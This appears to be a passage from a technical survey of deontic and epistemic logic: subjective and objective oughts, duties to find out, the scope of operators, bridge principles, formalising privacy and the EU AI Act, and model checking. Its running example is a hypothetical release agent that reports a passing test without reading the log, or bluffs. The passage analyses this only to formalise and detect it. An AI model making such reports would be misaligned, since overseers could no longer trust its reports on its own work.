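The only optimal choice is to bet on the side the coin shows. The agent therefore ought to bet whether the coin shows heads or tails, and because this holds in both states, it knows that it ought to bet. But it would be odd to tell the agent that it must give up a guaranteed 5 euros for a bet it may lose.

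*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) keeps Horty's obligation as the *objective* ought and adds a *subjective* one. For the subjective ought, one choice is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every state the agent cannot rule out. The agent subjectively ought to do what all the undominated choices guarantee. In the table no choice dominates any other, so the agent has no subjective obligation to bet.

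The other two puzzles change the payment for not betting:

- **Not betting pays 10.** Subjectively, the agent ought not to bet, because not betting is never worse and may be better. Objectively it has no such obligation, because a correct bet pays just as much.
- **Not betting pays 0.** Objectively, the agent ought to win, and it knows this. But it can't knowingly win, because it doesn't know which bet is correct. Subjectively, it ought to bet but has no obligation to win. (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list not betting among the undominated choices here, but by their definition either bet dominates it. Their conclusion about winning is unaffected.)

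So neither ought implies the other. The subjective ought is more useful for guiding an agent, because an agent that subjectively ought to do something knows that it ought to and can knowingly do it. The objective ought is better for judging afterwards how far an outcome fell short of what was possible.

### Does the logic need action types?

The subjective ought depends on comparing betting on heads when the coin shows heads with betting on heads when it shows tails. In stit theory these are two separate sets of histories, and nothing marks them as the same kind of action. In 2017 Horty and Eric Pacuit argued that the theory therefore needs *action types*, labels that group particular actions.

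Their argument, as Duijf and colleagues report it, compares two coin games. In the first the agent can see the coin, and in the second it cannot. In both, the agent has the ability to win in the weak sense of the face-down deck of cards, because one of the bets available to it wins. Only in the first does it know how. The obvious formulas don't express this difference in Horty and Pacuit's models:

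- K_a ◇[a]win is true in both games, because the agent knows that some bet would win.
- ◇K_a [a]win is false in both. Horty and Pacuit draw the arrows between whole moments, so an agent that considers a moment possible considers every history through it possible, including those where it makes the other bet. It never knows what it is doing.

They therefore introduced a new operator. An agent knowingly sees to it that φ if the *type* of action it performs guarantees φ in every state it can't rule out. This definition only makes sense if the same action types are available in all the states the agent can't tell apart.

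Duijf and colleagues reply that the arrows caused the problem. They redraw them so that the agent confuses two situations only if it confused them before and performs the same type of action in both. The formula ◇K_a [a]win is then true in the first game and false in the second, as it should be. More generally, they prove that for any φ that doesn't mention knowledge, K_a [a]φ is true in the redrawn model exactly where Horty and Pacuit's operator is true in the original. They leave open whether every model of their own kind can be turned back into one with action types.

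The theorem shows that the language doesn't need types. The modeller may still need them, since the redrawn arrows depend on which actions had the same label. Duijf and colleagues answer that a label explains nothing unless someone can say why two actions should share it. They also point out that familiar types break Horty and Pacuit's own condition. For example, an agent may have the action "open the window" available without knowing it, because it doesn't know whether the window is locked. Leaving types out also has a technical advantage. Duijf and colleagues give a finite set of axioms for their logic of knowledge and action, whereas Ramírez Abarca and Broersen say it is an open problem whether Horty's logic with types in the language has such a set.

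For a software agent, the action types are already available, because every tool call has a name and the log records it. An engineer can draw the arrows for K_a by treating two situations as distinguishable to the agent whenever it makes different calls in them. What the agent knows then depends on do(a, α), and K_a [a]φ needs no further operator.

### Obligations from expected value

The subjective ought is often no guide to action. In the Miners' Puzzle, which the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010, ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners survive if the rescuers block the shaft they are in, all ten die if the rescuers block the other one, and one dies if the rescuers block neither.

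| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Objectively, the rescuers ought to block the shaft that the miners are in. Given what they know, they should plainly leave both shafts open, but they have no subjective obligation to do so, because no action dominates another across the two possibilities.

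*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents Deontic Action Model Logic, which gets this right by averaging over the possible outcomes of each action. Each state has a number for how desirable it is, here the number of miners saved. The initial model has six states, one for each combination of the miners' location (A or B) and the number saved (10, 0 or 9). Each action has a condition that selects the states it could lead to. For example, blocking A keeps "in A, 10 saved" and "in B, 0 saved", so its expected value is their average, 5. The formula O_a(α | φ) is true if a can perform α, φ holds afterwards, and no other available action has a higher expected value. Blocking neither shaft has the highest expected value, 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

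Here φ has to be true after the action, so the bar doesn't mark a condition as it does in conditional obligation. Cignarale proves that formulas with the new operator can be translated into formulas without it if the language has an atom for "this action has the highest expected value".

Ties are a problem because they produce conflicting obligations. In Horty's first puzzle, all three choices have an expected value of 5, so the agent "ought" to bet on heads, to bet on tails and to refrain from betting. Cignarale accepts that obligations can conflict, but "is among the best" would be a better reading of O here than "is obligatory".

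The logic also treats all states as equally likely. Suppose that a good release is worth 10, keeping the old version 9 and a failing release 0. For an agent that has not read the log, deploying has an expected value of 5, so it ought to wait. But if 98% of test runs pass, the expected value of deploying is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, and the agent ought to deploy without looking. Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work, but the earlier *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) uses the probabilities that the agent itself assigns. In their logic, an agent ought to see to it that φ if *every* action with the highest expected value brings about φ, so a tie doesn't produce conflicting obligations.

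### When ignorance fails to excuse

The conclusion that the agent should deploy without looking rests on an incomplete list of options. The agent can also open the log first, then deploy if the tests passed and wait if they failed. This is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 9 = 9.98, so the agent ought to open the log unless doing so reduces that value by more than 0.18. The duty is stronger when the stakes are higher. If a failing release were worth −90, deploying without looking would be worth 8 and waiting 9, so the agent ought to open the log unless doing so reduced the value by more than 0.98.

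A duty to find out is therefore an ordinary obligation at an earlier moment. Its content is K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p, which means that the agent knows whether the tests passed. As with the guard, this obligation doesn't imply that the tests ought to pass or that they ought to fail.

The earlier moment matters because an agent's beliefs at the time of acting don't settle whether it is to blame. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give an example inspired by the 1982 film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly if the patient has eaten in the past eight hours. The patient ate a full meal an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong, so the anaesthetist gives the drug and the patient dies. She caused the death, but they argue that she isn't culpable, because she acted on a false but justified belief. Given her beliefs, she even ought to have given the drug.

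The release agent that reads a stale log, with no sign that it is stale, is in her position. An agent that assumes a pass without opening the log has the same belief. If it also assigns the same probabilities, it has the same belief-based obligation to deploy, because that obligation does not depend on where the belief came from. However, only the second agent broke a duty to find out.

Ignorance doesn't excuse an agent, then, if it ought to have found out, given what it knew earlier, and could knowingly have done so. The second condition excuses an agent that can't access the log or never learned that it exists. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen similarly excuse a doctor who doesn't know how to stop a patient's bleeding. Whether the doctor should have learned how is a question about an earlier duty. Such questions could go back indefinitely, but the effort of finding out limits the duty to do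 so. It is reasonable to expect an agent to check the date on a log, but not to rerun every test before every report.

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) builds on three categories of Broersen's to classify what an agent is responsible for. An agent is *causally* responsible for what it brings about, *informationally* responsible if it does so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it does so knowingly and intentionally. Each category has an active form, for contributing to an outcome, and a passive form, for letting something happen that the agent could have prevented. An agent that deploys a failing program without reading the log is only causally responsible for the failing release. But it knew that it was leaving the log unopened, so it is informationally responsible, in the passive form, for its ignorance. If a rule forbids only what an agent does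 knowingly, the agent could avoid every violation by never opening a log, unless a separate rule required it to find out.

Sometimes the duty lies with someone else who already knows. In an example from Cignarale, Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first drug almost always works but does nothing for people with a certain allergy, and the second works 40% of the time for everyone. The patient has the allergy, which Bethany knows but Alice doesn't. Given what Alice knows, the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first, which will fail. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, the values become 0 and 40, and Alice ought to give the second.

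Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to tell Alice, but the expected values don't establish this. Alice's two choices are still equally likely in the model when Bethany decides whether to speak, so speaking and staying silent both have a value of 20 for Bethany. The condition after the bar, that Alice ought to give the second drug *and knows of the allergy*, is what favours speaking. The values alone would establish the duty only if the model included a prediction that Alice will do what she ought to do.

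## Writing a rule as a formula

A duty to know *whether* the tests passed is harmless, while a duty to know *that* they passed implies that they ought to pass. When a rule also mentions what the agent says, the order of "say", "know" and "ought" matters just as much, because each order gives a different rule.

### Order and scope

The scope of an operator is the part of the formula that it applies to. These three formulas differ only in scope and order, and all of them resemble the release agent's rule:

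| Formula | In English |
|---|---|
| O(say(a, p) → K_a p) | It ought to be that the agent says the tests passed only if it knows that they did |
| say(a, p) → O K_a p | If the agent says the tests passed, it ought to know that they did |
| ¬K_a p → O ¬say(a, p) | If the agent does not know that the tests passed, it ought not to say that they did |

Suppose the agent reports a pass at s4, where the tests failed and it has not read the log. The agent stays silent in the ideal versions of s4, so O(say(a, p) → K_a p) is true, and the agent has broken this rule. But say(a, p) → O K_a p is false, because the agent does not know in those ideal states that the tests passed. If the team adopted this second formula as its rule, a bluff would create a duty to know that the tests passed, and by Åqvist's argument the tests ought to have passed. The rule would not forbid the bluff. The second formula is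 also true of any agent that stays silent, even if there are no rules at all, because say(a, p) is then false.

The literal translation of the team's rule is ¬K_a p → O ¬say(a, p). "The agent may report a pass only if it knows" is P say(a, p) → K_a p, which is equivalent by the definition of P. Suppose that at s3 the agent has not read the log, and the ideal course is to open it and then report the pass. In that ideal state the agent knows what it says, so O(say(a, p) → K_a p) is true at s3. But ¬K_a p → O ¬say(a, p) is false there, because the agent does not know p and is not obliged to stay silent. An agent can comply with O(say(a, p) → K_a p) either by reading the log first or by saying nothing, but under ¬K_a p → O ¬say(a, p) an agent that has not read the log must stay silent.

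Both formulas count the same sent messages as violations, so a monitor can use either. The conditional obligation O(¬say(a, p) | ¬K_a p) is better for guiding the agent before it sends a message. It compares only states where the agent does not know the result, so it requires the agent not to report the result in those states, but is still consistent with it being better to read the log and then report.

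The order of K_a and O matters too. Let *signed* mean that the reviewer has signed the release:

- **K_a O signed**: the agent knows that the reviewer ought to sign. This may be true even if nobody expects the agent to find out whether the reviewer did.
- **O K_a signed**: it ought to be that the agent knows that the reviewer has signed. This may be true even if the agent has never read the rule, in which case K_a O signed is false.

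Both formulas imply that the reviewer ought to sign, so an engineer who checks only for that consequence will not notice if she has written the wrong one.

Rules about time have the same problem. Let G mean "at every later moment" and let d mean that the agent deploys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* distinguishes OGφ, an obligation to make φ true always, from GOφ, an obligation that is always in force. If on Monday the team bans all further releases, OG¬d is true that day. If a manager lifts the ban on Thursday, GO¬d was false on Monday, because on Friday the agent is no longer obliged not to deploy. "Report by five o'clock" is also unclear. It may mean that the agent is obliged this morning to report before five, or that at every moment until five it is obliged to report. On the second reading, someone has to add that reporting ends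 the obligation, or an agent that reports at noon will still be obliged to report at three.

Quantifiers have scope as well. K_a ∃x failed(x) means the agent knows that some test failed, and ∃x K_a failed(x) means there is a particular test that the agent knows failed. If the log ends with "1 of 300 tests failed" and doesn't name the test, only the first formula is true. A rule to report "any test the agent knows to have failed" would then require no report if it uses the second formula.

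### Bridge principles

One can combine two modal logics by putting their axioms side by side. In a logic of knowledge and belief made this way, an agent could know that the tests passed without believing it, because no axiom connects the two operators. A *bridge principle* is an axiom that connects them. The encyclopedia, following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, defines it as an axiom containing a letter, such as φ, that occurs within the scope of an operator from each logic. An example is K_a φ → B_a φ, "what an agent knows, it believes".

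This principle has a surprising consequence if knowledge obeys S5 and belief obeys KD45:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B_a K_a p | assumption: the agent believes that it knows p |
| 2 | ¬K_a p | assumption: it does not know p |
| 3 | K_a ¬K_a p | from 2, by principle 5 |
| 4 | B_a ¬K_a p | from 3, by the bridge principle |
| 5 | B_a(K_a p ∧ ¬K_a p) | from 1 and 4 |

Line 5 contradicts principle D, since the agent would believe a contradiction. So an agent that believes it knows something always does know it. The model therefore rules out the natural description of the stale-log example, that the agent wrongly thinks it knows the tests passed. In the model, the agent believes that the tests passed but also knows that it does not know this.

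Frans Voorbraak, who described the problem in 1993, proposed giving up K_a φ → B_a φ. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets instead weaken knowledge so that principle 5 no longer holds. They rank states by how plausible the agent finds them. The agent believes what is true in the most plausible states, and it knows φ at a state if φ is true in that state and in every state at least as plausible.

This works well for the stale log. Suppose the agent has read a log that records a pass. It considers a current log most plausible, and it considers a stale log with passing tests as plausible as one with failing tests. If the log is current, the agent knows that the tests passed. If the log is stale and the tests failed, the agent believes that it knows but does not. If the log is stale and the tests happened to pass, it does not know either, because a failure is just as plausible. The possibility of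 an unlikely fault therefore no longer rules out knowledge in ordinary cases. However, someone has to supply the plausibility ranking.

Another principle, K_a φ → G K_a φ, is meant to say that an agent never forgets, but it can also rule out learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the case where φ is about the agent's own ignorance. At s3 the agent does not know whether the tests passed and, by principle 5, knows that it doesn't. If it never loses this knowledge, it will always know that it is ignorant, so it can never learn the result. Sergot's version, K_a X φ → X K_a φ, avoids this because it applies only to what the agent knows about the *next* moment, and an agent that is about to open the log does not know that it will still be ignorant then.

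An engineer might also assume that the agent can find out any truth, φ → ◇K_a φ, because it has access to every file. The logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that defeats this principle. At s3 the tests passed and the agent does not know that they did. The proof about Moore's sentence showed that the agent cannot know this whole conjunction in any state. So if every truth is knowable, there can be no state like s3, and the agent already knows every truth. Restricting the principle to atoms such as p removes the problem, since the agent can come to know p by opening the log.

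Bridge principles between duty and knowledge need the same care. The encyclopedia describes a physician who has no duty to help a neighbour having a heart attack unless she knows about it. The formula should make her duty depend on knowing of the heart attack, because she is ignorant of that fact and not of a rule. The more general formula O φ → K_a O φ, "an agent has only the duties it knows of", would excuse everyone who has not read the rules.

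### The release agent's 24 options

In a small model, an engineer can compare two rules by listing every case. The release agent can be in four states. In each, it can deploy or hold, and it can say "passed", say "failed" or stay silent, so there are 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. Consider two rules:

- **The truth rule**: deploy only if the tests passed, and say only what is true.
- **The knowledge rule**: deploy only if the tests are known to have passed, and say only what is known.

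In symbols, the truth rule consists of O(do(a, deploy) → p), O(say(a, p) → p) and O(say(a, ¬p) → ¬p). In the knowledge rule, K_a p replaces p and K_a ¬p replaces ¬p after the arrows.

| State | Truth rule allows | Number | Knowledge rule allows | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: passed, read | deploy or hold, with "passed" or silence | 4 | the same | 4 |
| s2: failed, read | hold, with "failed" or silence | 2 | the same | 2 |
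| s3: passed, unread | deploy or hold, with "passed" or silence | 4 | hold in silence | 1 |
| s4: failed, unread | hold, with "failed" or silence | 2 | hold in silence | 1 |
| Total | | 12 | | 8 |

The truth rule allows four combinations that the knowledge rule forbids. At s3, the agent can deploy and say "passed", deploy in silence, or hold and say "passed". At s4, it can hold and say "failed". In each case the agent complies with the truth rule by luck, because the same behaviour would have broken it if the tests had gone the other way.

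An agent that cannot tell s3 from s4 will behave the same way in both, unless it chooses at random. The only behaviour that satisfies the truth rule in both states is to hold and say nothing, which is what the knowledge rule requires. Over many runs, the truth rule therefore also catches an agent that does not look, if the tests sometimes fail, but it may miss one in a single run or in a trial that uses only good programs.

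Both rules allow an agent to hold in silence forever. If the team adds a duty to report a known failure, the agent can no longer hold in silence at s2, and the knowledge rule allows seven combinations.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Some researchers have built complete languages for such rules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, which adds modal operators to the event calculus. K(a, t, φ) means that a knows φ at time t, and B(a, t, φ) means that a believes it. S(a, b, t, φ) means that a tells b that φ. Further operators express perception, common knowledge, desire and intention. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that a ought to make χ true if φ holds, where χ has to state that an agent performs, or does not perform, an action. The release agent's rule becomes:

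O(a, t, ¬K(a, t, Holds(passed, t)), ¬happens(action(a, report), t))

If the agent doesn't know that the tests passed, it ought not to report a pass. The grammar does not allow O(say(a, p) → K_a p), because only an action or its absence can fill the last place. An engineer also needs an axiom that connects the action *report* to S.

The calculus gives its operators meaning through inference rules rather than possible worlds. A theorem prover alternates between applying these rules and calling an ordinary first-order prover. Before each call, it replaces every modal formula with an atom so that the first-order prover cannot swap one name for another inside "knows".

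Under one rule, if s tells h that φ, then h believes that s believes φ. The hearer need not believe φ, which is sensible, but always takes the speaker to be sincere. Suppose Bob already believes that the release agent has read about a failure and that the agent believes the tests failed. If the agent now tells him that they passed, Bob also believes that the agent believes they passed. In this calculus, believers accept everything that follows from their beliefs, so Bob concludes that the agent believes every proposition and cannot simply conclude that it is lying.

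Knowledge and belief also last forever in this calculus. This is less harmful for knowledge than K_a φ → G K_a φ, because each formula states a time. An agent that doesn't know the result at nine remembers at ten only that it didn't know *at nine*. The rule is a mistake for belief, at least for agents that can be wrong. If an agent assumes at nine that the result is a pass and reads at ten that it is a failure, it keeps the old belief, adds the new one and contradicts itself.

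Under a further rule, an agent intends to do something if it ought to do it and believes that it ought to. This rule suits a well-behaved agent but not a monitor, which has to look for agents that recognise a duty but don't intend to fulfil it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the calculus by applying the doctrine of double effect to two trolley cases. Their program requires that the action is not forbidden, that its net benefit exceeds a threshold, that the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, and that the harm is not a means to the good. To check whether the harm is a means, the program removes everything that mentions the person harmed and checks whether the others still survive. Each case needed fewer than 40 formulas. Simulating the events took about a second or less, and checking prohibitions and intentions took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. Checking whether the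 harm was a means took 0.49 seconds for switching the trolley and 0.055 seconds for pushing the man.

These are two of 19 trolley problems from an experiment with human subjects, and the researchers supplied by hand the duty to save the two people. The duty is that neither person dies, but their own grammar does not allow an outcome after O. Their printed formula for "the action is not forbidden" is also wrong. It should require that nobody can prove O(…, ¬happens(…)), but an extra "¬" before the O makes it require that nobody can prove the action *permitted*, which is nearly the opposite.

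To apply the test to an existing system, an engineer needs access to the system's intentions and the prohibitions on it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think a complete black box cannot be verified. The engineer can ask such a system what it intends, but the test result then depends on the system's honesty.

### A language for privacy

Rights to privacy need even longer chains of operators, because they concern what one party must let another party control about the knowledge of a third. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, combine four operators: E_a for bringing about, K_a for knowledge, a directed obligation O_{a,b} for what a owes to b, and □ for necessity. They assume no bridge principles. Let φ be a fact about Ann, such as that she is ill. Ann is a, Bob is b and a company is c:

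| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E_c K_b φ | The company informs Bob of φ |
| E_c ◇K_b φ | The company gives Bob access to φ |
| ◇E_a ¬K_b φ | Ann can keep Bob from knowing φ |
| ◇E_a ¬◇K_b φ | Ann can deny Bob access to φ |
| O_{c,a} E_c ◇E_a ¬◇K_b φ | The company owes it to Ann to ensure that she can deny Bob access |

Different theories of privacy lead to different formulas. If privacy is control over one's own information, as the lawyer Alan Westin argued in 1967, Ann needs the ability in the last two rows. The philosopher Beate Rössler pointed out that some people cannot keep everyone out. A carer, for example, will inevitably see that Ann is ill. Ann's right is then a power over the carer's duties, which lets her forbid the carer to give anyone else access.

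The formula O_{s,a} E_s ◇E_a ¬◇K_b φ makes the state, s, responsible for Ann's control over her data. Markovich and colleagues find this too strong, because legislators make rules and do not build technical systems. Under O_{s,a} E_s O_{c,a} E_c ◇E_a ¬◇K_b φ, the state owes Ann only a law that places this duty on the company, c. For a right to transparency, Markovich and colleagues require the company to let Ann know *whether* Bob has access, which avoids Åqvist's paradox.

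However, their logic has an unwanted consequence even without bridge principles. They give □ all the principles of S5, and this undermines Ann's control:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ◇E_a ¬◇K_b φ | Ann can deny Bob access |
| 2 | ◇¬◇K_b φ | from 1, since what an agent brings about is true |
| 3 | ¬□◇K_b φ | from 2, by the definition of ◇ |
| 4 | ◇K_b φ → □◇K_b φ | principle 5 for □, written with diamonds |
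| 5 | ¬◇K_b φ | from 3 and 4 |

Ann can deny Bob access only if he has none already. A duty to give her control therefore implies a duty to ensure that Bob has no access, even if she wants to share the information with him. Without principle 5 for □, the proof fails at line 4, because something possible now can become impossible after Ann acts. Markovich and colleagues present their logic as a first step and expect to revise it where its consequences are counterintuitive.

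### From written rules to formulas

Most rules exist only as text, so somebody has to translate them. The European AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, shows how many operators a real law needs. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, read the Act for its modal notions and began testing logics for them with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs and helps to find them:

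| Notion | Example in the Act | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty, prohibition, permission | "shall", "shall not", "may" | yes |
| Duty after a breach | correcting a system that does not conform (Article 20) | yes |
| Duty of a particular agent | duties of providers or importers | yes, with problems |
| Belief | "consider or have reason to consider" (Article 20) | no |
| Time | checks before a system goes on the market (Article 23) | no |
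| Exception | police use of live biometric identification (Article 5) | no |
| Vagueness | "strictly necessary" (Article 5) | no |

Prohibitions and duties after a breach worked well. The software proved the conclusions that should follow and found counterexamples to those that should not. In one test, it found a counterexample to the claim that a provider whose system breaks the rules ought to kill everyone. This is a useful check because in standard deontic logic two conflicting duties would make everything obligatory. Duties of particular agents were harder. The program that searches for models found none for a stit-based logic, probably because that logic has only infinite models. For two simpler logics, it found a model with two states for one but only a model with a single state for the other.

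Article 20 requires a provider to act if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform. The tested formula instead requires action if the system does not in fact conform. The two conditions differ if the system has a fault that nobody could have noticed, or if a provider wrongly believes a sound system is faulty. A belief operator would help only with "considers". A provider may have reason to think its system is faulty without believing it, so the formula also needs a notion of evidence.

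The translation also contains a questionable negation. To complete the pattern of Chisholm's puzzle, it adds that if a system conforms, the provider *must not* take corrective action (O ¬correct). Lawniczak notes that "need not" (¬O correct) might be a better reading. That reading is clearly better, because there is no reason for the Act to forbid a provider from improving a system that already conforms.

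Language models can translate rules into formulas much faster than people, but they make mistakes of their own. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translated five policy documents of the Asian Institute of Technology. Its program extracted 443 rules from 1,663 sentences. A language model, Mistral 7B, labelled each rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition and wrote it as a formula. A fixed procedure then turned the formula into a constraint that a computer can check against a database. Mistral 7B is small and old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

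The model labelled 86.9% of the rules correctly, but permissions were much harder than obligations:

| Type of rule | Correct | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 290 | 308 | 94% |
| Permission | 49 | 75 | 65% |
| Prohibition | 46 | 60 | 77% |

It read 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. "May" is difficult because it can express either permission or uncertainty. People found it hard too, and the researchers had to correct 12 of their own labels. Ten of these involved "may" in the sense of uncertainty, and two involved "may not", which normally means ¬P φ ("it is not permitted that φ") rather than P ¬φ ("it is permitted that not φ").

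On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the model's average F1 score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and its score for permissions fell to 0.038. Leases often grant a tenant permission with the phrase "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation.

The model produced a well-formed formula for 351 of the 443 rules, or 79.2%. Of the 92 failures, 66 involved long or compound sentences or lists, 23 were formatting errors, and 3 involved several modal words or negations. The researchers found no rule that needed more than first-order logic with O, P and F.

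A well-formed formula can still be wrong. Kaewsawee and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule that all students must pay tuition fees before each semester. Their formula is ∀x (Student(x) → O payFee(x)), which leaves out "before each semester". The resulting constraint requires only one payment, so a student who has paid once satisfies it in every later semester. Another rule permits students to live off campus from their second semester, but its formula permits this from the start. First-order logic can express both conditions, but counting well-formed formulas doesn't reveal that they are missing.

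Predicate names cause a further problem. A constraint on *transfersData* matches nothing in a database that uses the name *DataTransfer* for the same thing. The model used the database's name for only one of 15 rules from the EU's data protection regulation. When the researchers gave it a list of names to choose from and corrected near misses automatically, the names were right for 11 of the rules.

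Their standard pattern also puts O after the arrow. This is harmless for students, because being a student is the condition under which the duty applies. But the same pattern turns "an agent that reports a pass must know that the tests passed" into say(a, p) → O K_a p, which does not forbid reporting a pass without that knowledge.

Trying a formula on concrete cases is a better test than checking its grammar. Kaewsawee and colleagues tried 69 of their constraints on examples that should pass and examples that should fail, and reached an F1 score of 0.866. An engineer can do the same with the release agent's 24 combinations, for instance by showing the team the case where the agent deploys a good program without opening the log and asking whether they would accept it. If they would not, they need the formula that includes K_a.

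## Checking a model of the agent against a formula

The release agent's 24 combinations describe what it can do at a single moment, and an engineer can check them by hand. Over a whole run the agent makes many choices, and there are soon too many cases to check by hand. A model checker is a program that checks them all. The engineer gives it a formula and a model that specifies which global states can follow which. The program works out whether the formula is true in every run, and if it isn't, most model checkers print a run that violates it.

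### Labelling the states

The usual algorithm finds the states where each part of the formula is true, starting with the smallest parts. Suppose a careless version of the release agent can open the log but can also report a pass without reading it. Its local state records what it has read and whether it is now reporting.

| State | Tests | Log | Agent | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
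| s1 | passed | read | silent | s1, s5 |
| s2 | failed | read | silent | s2 |
| s3 | passed | unread | silent | s1, s6 |
| s4 | failed | unread | silent | s2, s7 |
| s5 | passed | read | reports a pass | s1 |
| s6 | passed | unread | reports a pass | s3 |
| s7 | failed | unread | reports a pass | s4 |

Every run starts at s3 or s4. The rule is AG(say(a, p) → K_a p), where AG φ means that φ is true now and at every later moment of every possible run.

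The program first collects the reachable states. It starts with s3 and s4, adds their next states, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. Here it reaches all seven. It then labels them:

| Part of the formula | Step | True at |
|---|---|---|
| p | look it up in the valuation | s1, s3, s5, s6 |
| say(a, p) | look it up in the valuation | s5, s6, s7 |
| K_a p | remove every state that shares a's local state with a state where p is false | s1, s5 |
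| say(a, p) → K_a p | remove the states where a reports a pass without knowing p | s1, s2, s3, s4, s5 |
| AG(say(a, p) → K_a p) | remove every state with a next state outside the set, and repeat until nothing changes | s1, s2, s5 |

In the step for K_a, K_a p is false at s2, s4 and s7 because p is false there. It is also false at s3 and s6, because the agent can't tell s3 from s4 or s6 from s7. In the step for AG, the program removes s3 because it leads to s6, and s4 because it leads to s7. None of the remaining states leads to s3 or s4, so the program stops. Neither starting state remains, so the agent can break the rule, as the run from s3 to s6 shows.

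If the programmer removes the option of reporting before reading, s6 and s7 become unreachable, and the rule is true at all five remaining states. For a nested formula such as K_b K_a p, the program first labels the states where K_a p is true, then uses those labels in the step for K_b.

### Coping with many states

Each new yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Twenty such variables can give about a million states, and a hundred can give about 10³⁰, which is too many to list. This growth is called the state explosion problem. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) surveys two ways to handle it when formulas involve knowledge.

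**Decision diagrams.** A program can store a set of states as a decision diagram, which is a series of questions about the variables, instead of as a list. For the set of states where a ∨ (b ∧ c) is true, a full tree of questions about a, b and c has eight endings. But if a is true, the answers about b and c don't matter, and merging the branches that make no difference leaves a diagram with three questions. The set of states where the tests passed needs only one question, even in a model with a million states.

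If the questions always come in the same order, each set has exactly one smallest diagram. The program can therefore check whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams. This is how it detects that the step for AG has stopped removing states. All the labelling steps work directly on the diagrams. The method often helps, but some sets still need enormous diagrams.

MCMAS is a free model checker for interpreted systems. Its input lists each agent's local states and actions, a protocol that gives the actions available in each local state, and rules for how the local state changes. Another tool, MCK, also supports agents with perfect recall.

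Lomuscio and Penczek use a puzzle about anonymity to illustrate how large a model can be checked. Three cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid. They want to know whether the agency paid, without exposing a colleague who did. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she sees are the same or different, but one who paid announces the opposite. If an odd number of them say "different", a cryptographer paid. The formula to check is that, in this case, a cryptographer who didn't pay knows that one of the others did, but doesn't know which. Model checkers have verified this for eight or more cryptographers, in models with about 10³⁶ states.

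**Bounded search.** A program can also check only runs of up to k steps. It expresses the claim that one of these runs breaks the rule as a formula of ordinary propositional logic and gives it to a SAT solver, which looks for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the program increases k and tries again.

When the formula involves knowledge, the search needs more than one run. To show that the careless release agent reports a pass without knowing that the tests passed, the solver needs the run from s3 to s6 and the run from s4 to s7, which ends in the same local state but with the tests failed. Both runs take one step, so the solver finds the breach at k = 1. Bounded search is good at finding short breaches like this one. Proving that there are no breaches may require increasing k until the search covers the whole model.

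### Marking states as correct or faulty

The model above contains a faulty agent but does not mark s6 and s7 as faults. *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, by Lomuscio and Sergot, divides each agent's local states into green states, where the agent is working correctly, and red states, where it is not. The release agent has the same local state in s6 and s7. That state is red, and its other local states are green.

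O_i φ is true if φ is true in every global state where agent i's local state is green. O_a(say(a, p) → p) is true of the careless agent because the only green state in which it reports a pass is s5, and p is true there. Lomuscio and Sergot warn against reading O_i φ as "it is obligatory for i that φ", because it describes what holds whenever i works correctly, which may include things that i cannot influence.

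The green states are the same whatever state the system is in, so O_i φ is true either at every global state or at none. This makes it easy to compute. If φ fails at some state where i is green, the program removes every state, and otherwise it keeps them all. But it also means O_i alone can't express a duty that begins only after a violation. Lomuscio and Sergot mention that the green states could depend on the agent's present state but don't develop the idea.

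They also introduce an operator for knowledge that relies on another agent. K_i^j φ means that i knows φ *on the assumption that j is working correctly*. It is true if φ is true in every global state that i can't tell from the present one and in which j is green. Both operators have simple definitions if the language has an atom green_j for "j's local state is green" and a box □ for "in every global state":

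- O_j φ is □(green_j → φ), which resembles Anderson's definition of obligation.
- K_i^j φ is K_i(green_j → φ), ordinary knowledge of a conditional.

Principle T fails for K_i^j because, if j is faulty, the conditional is true even when φ is false. If i *knows* that j is faulty, K_i^j φ is true for every φ, including contradictions. An engineer who relies on this operator should therefore also check that i considers it possible that j is working.

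### The bit transmission problem

In the bit transmission problem, introduced earlier, a sender S repeats a bit, 0 or 1, over an unreliable channel until an acknowledgement from the receiver R gets through. S's local state consists of its bit and whether it has received an acknowledgement. R's local state is "nothing", 0 or 1.

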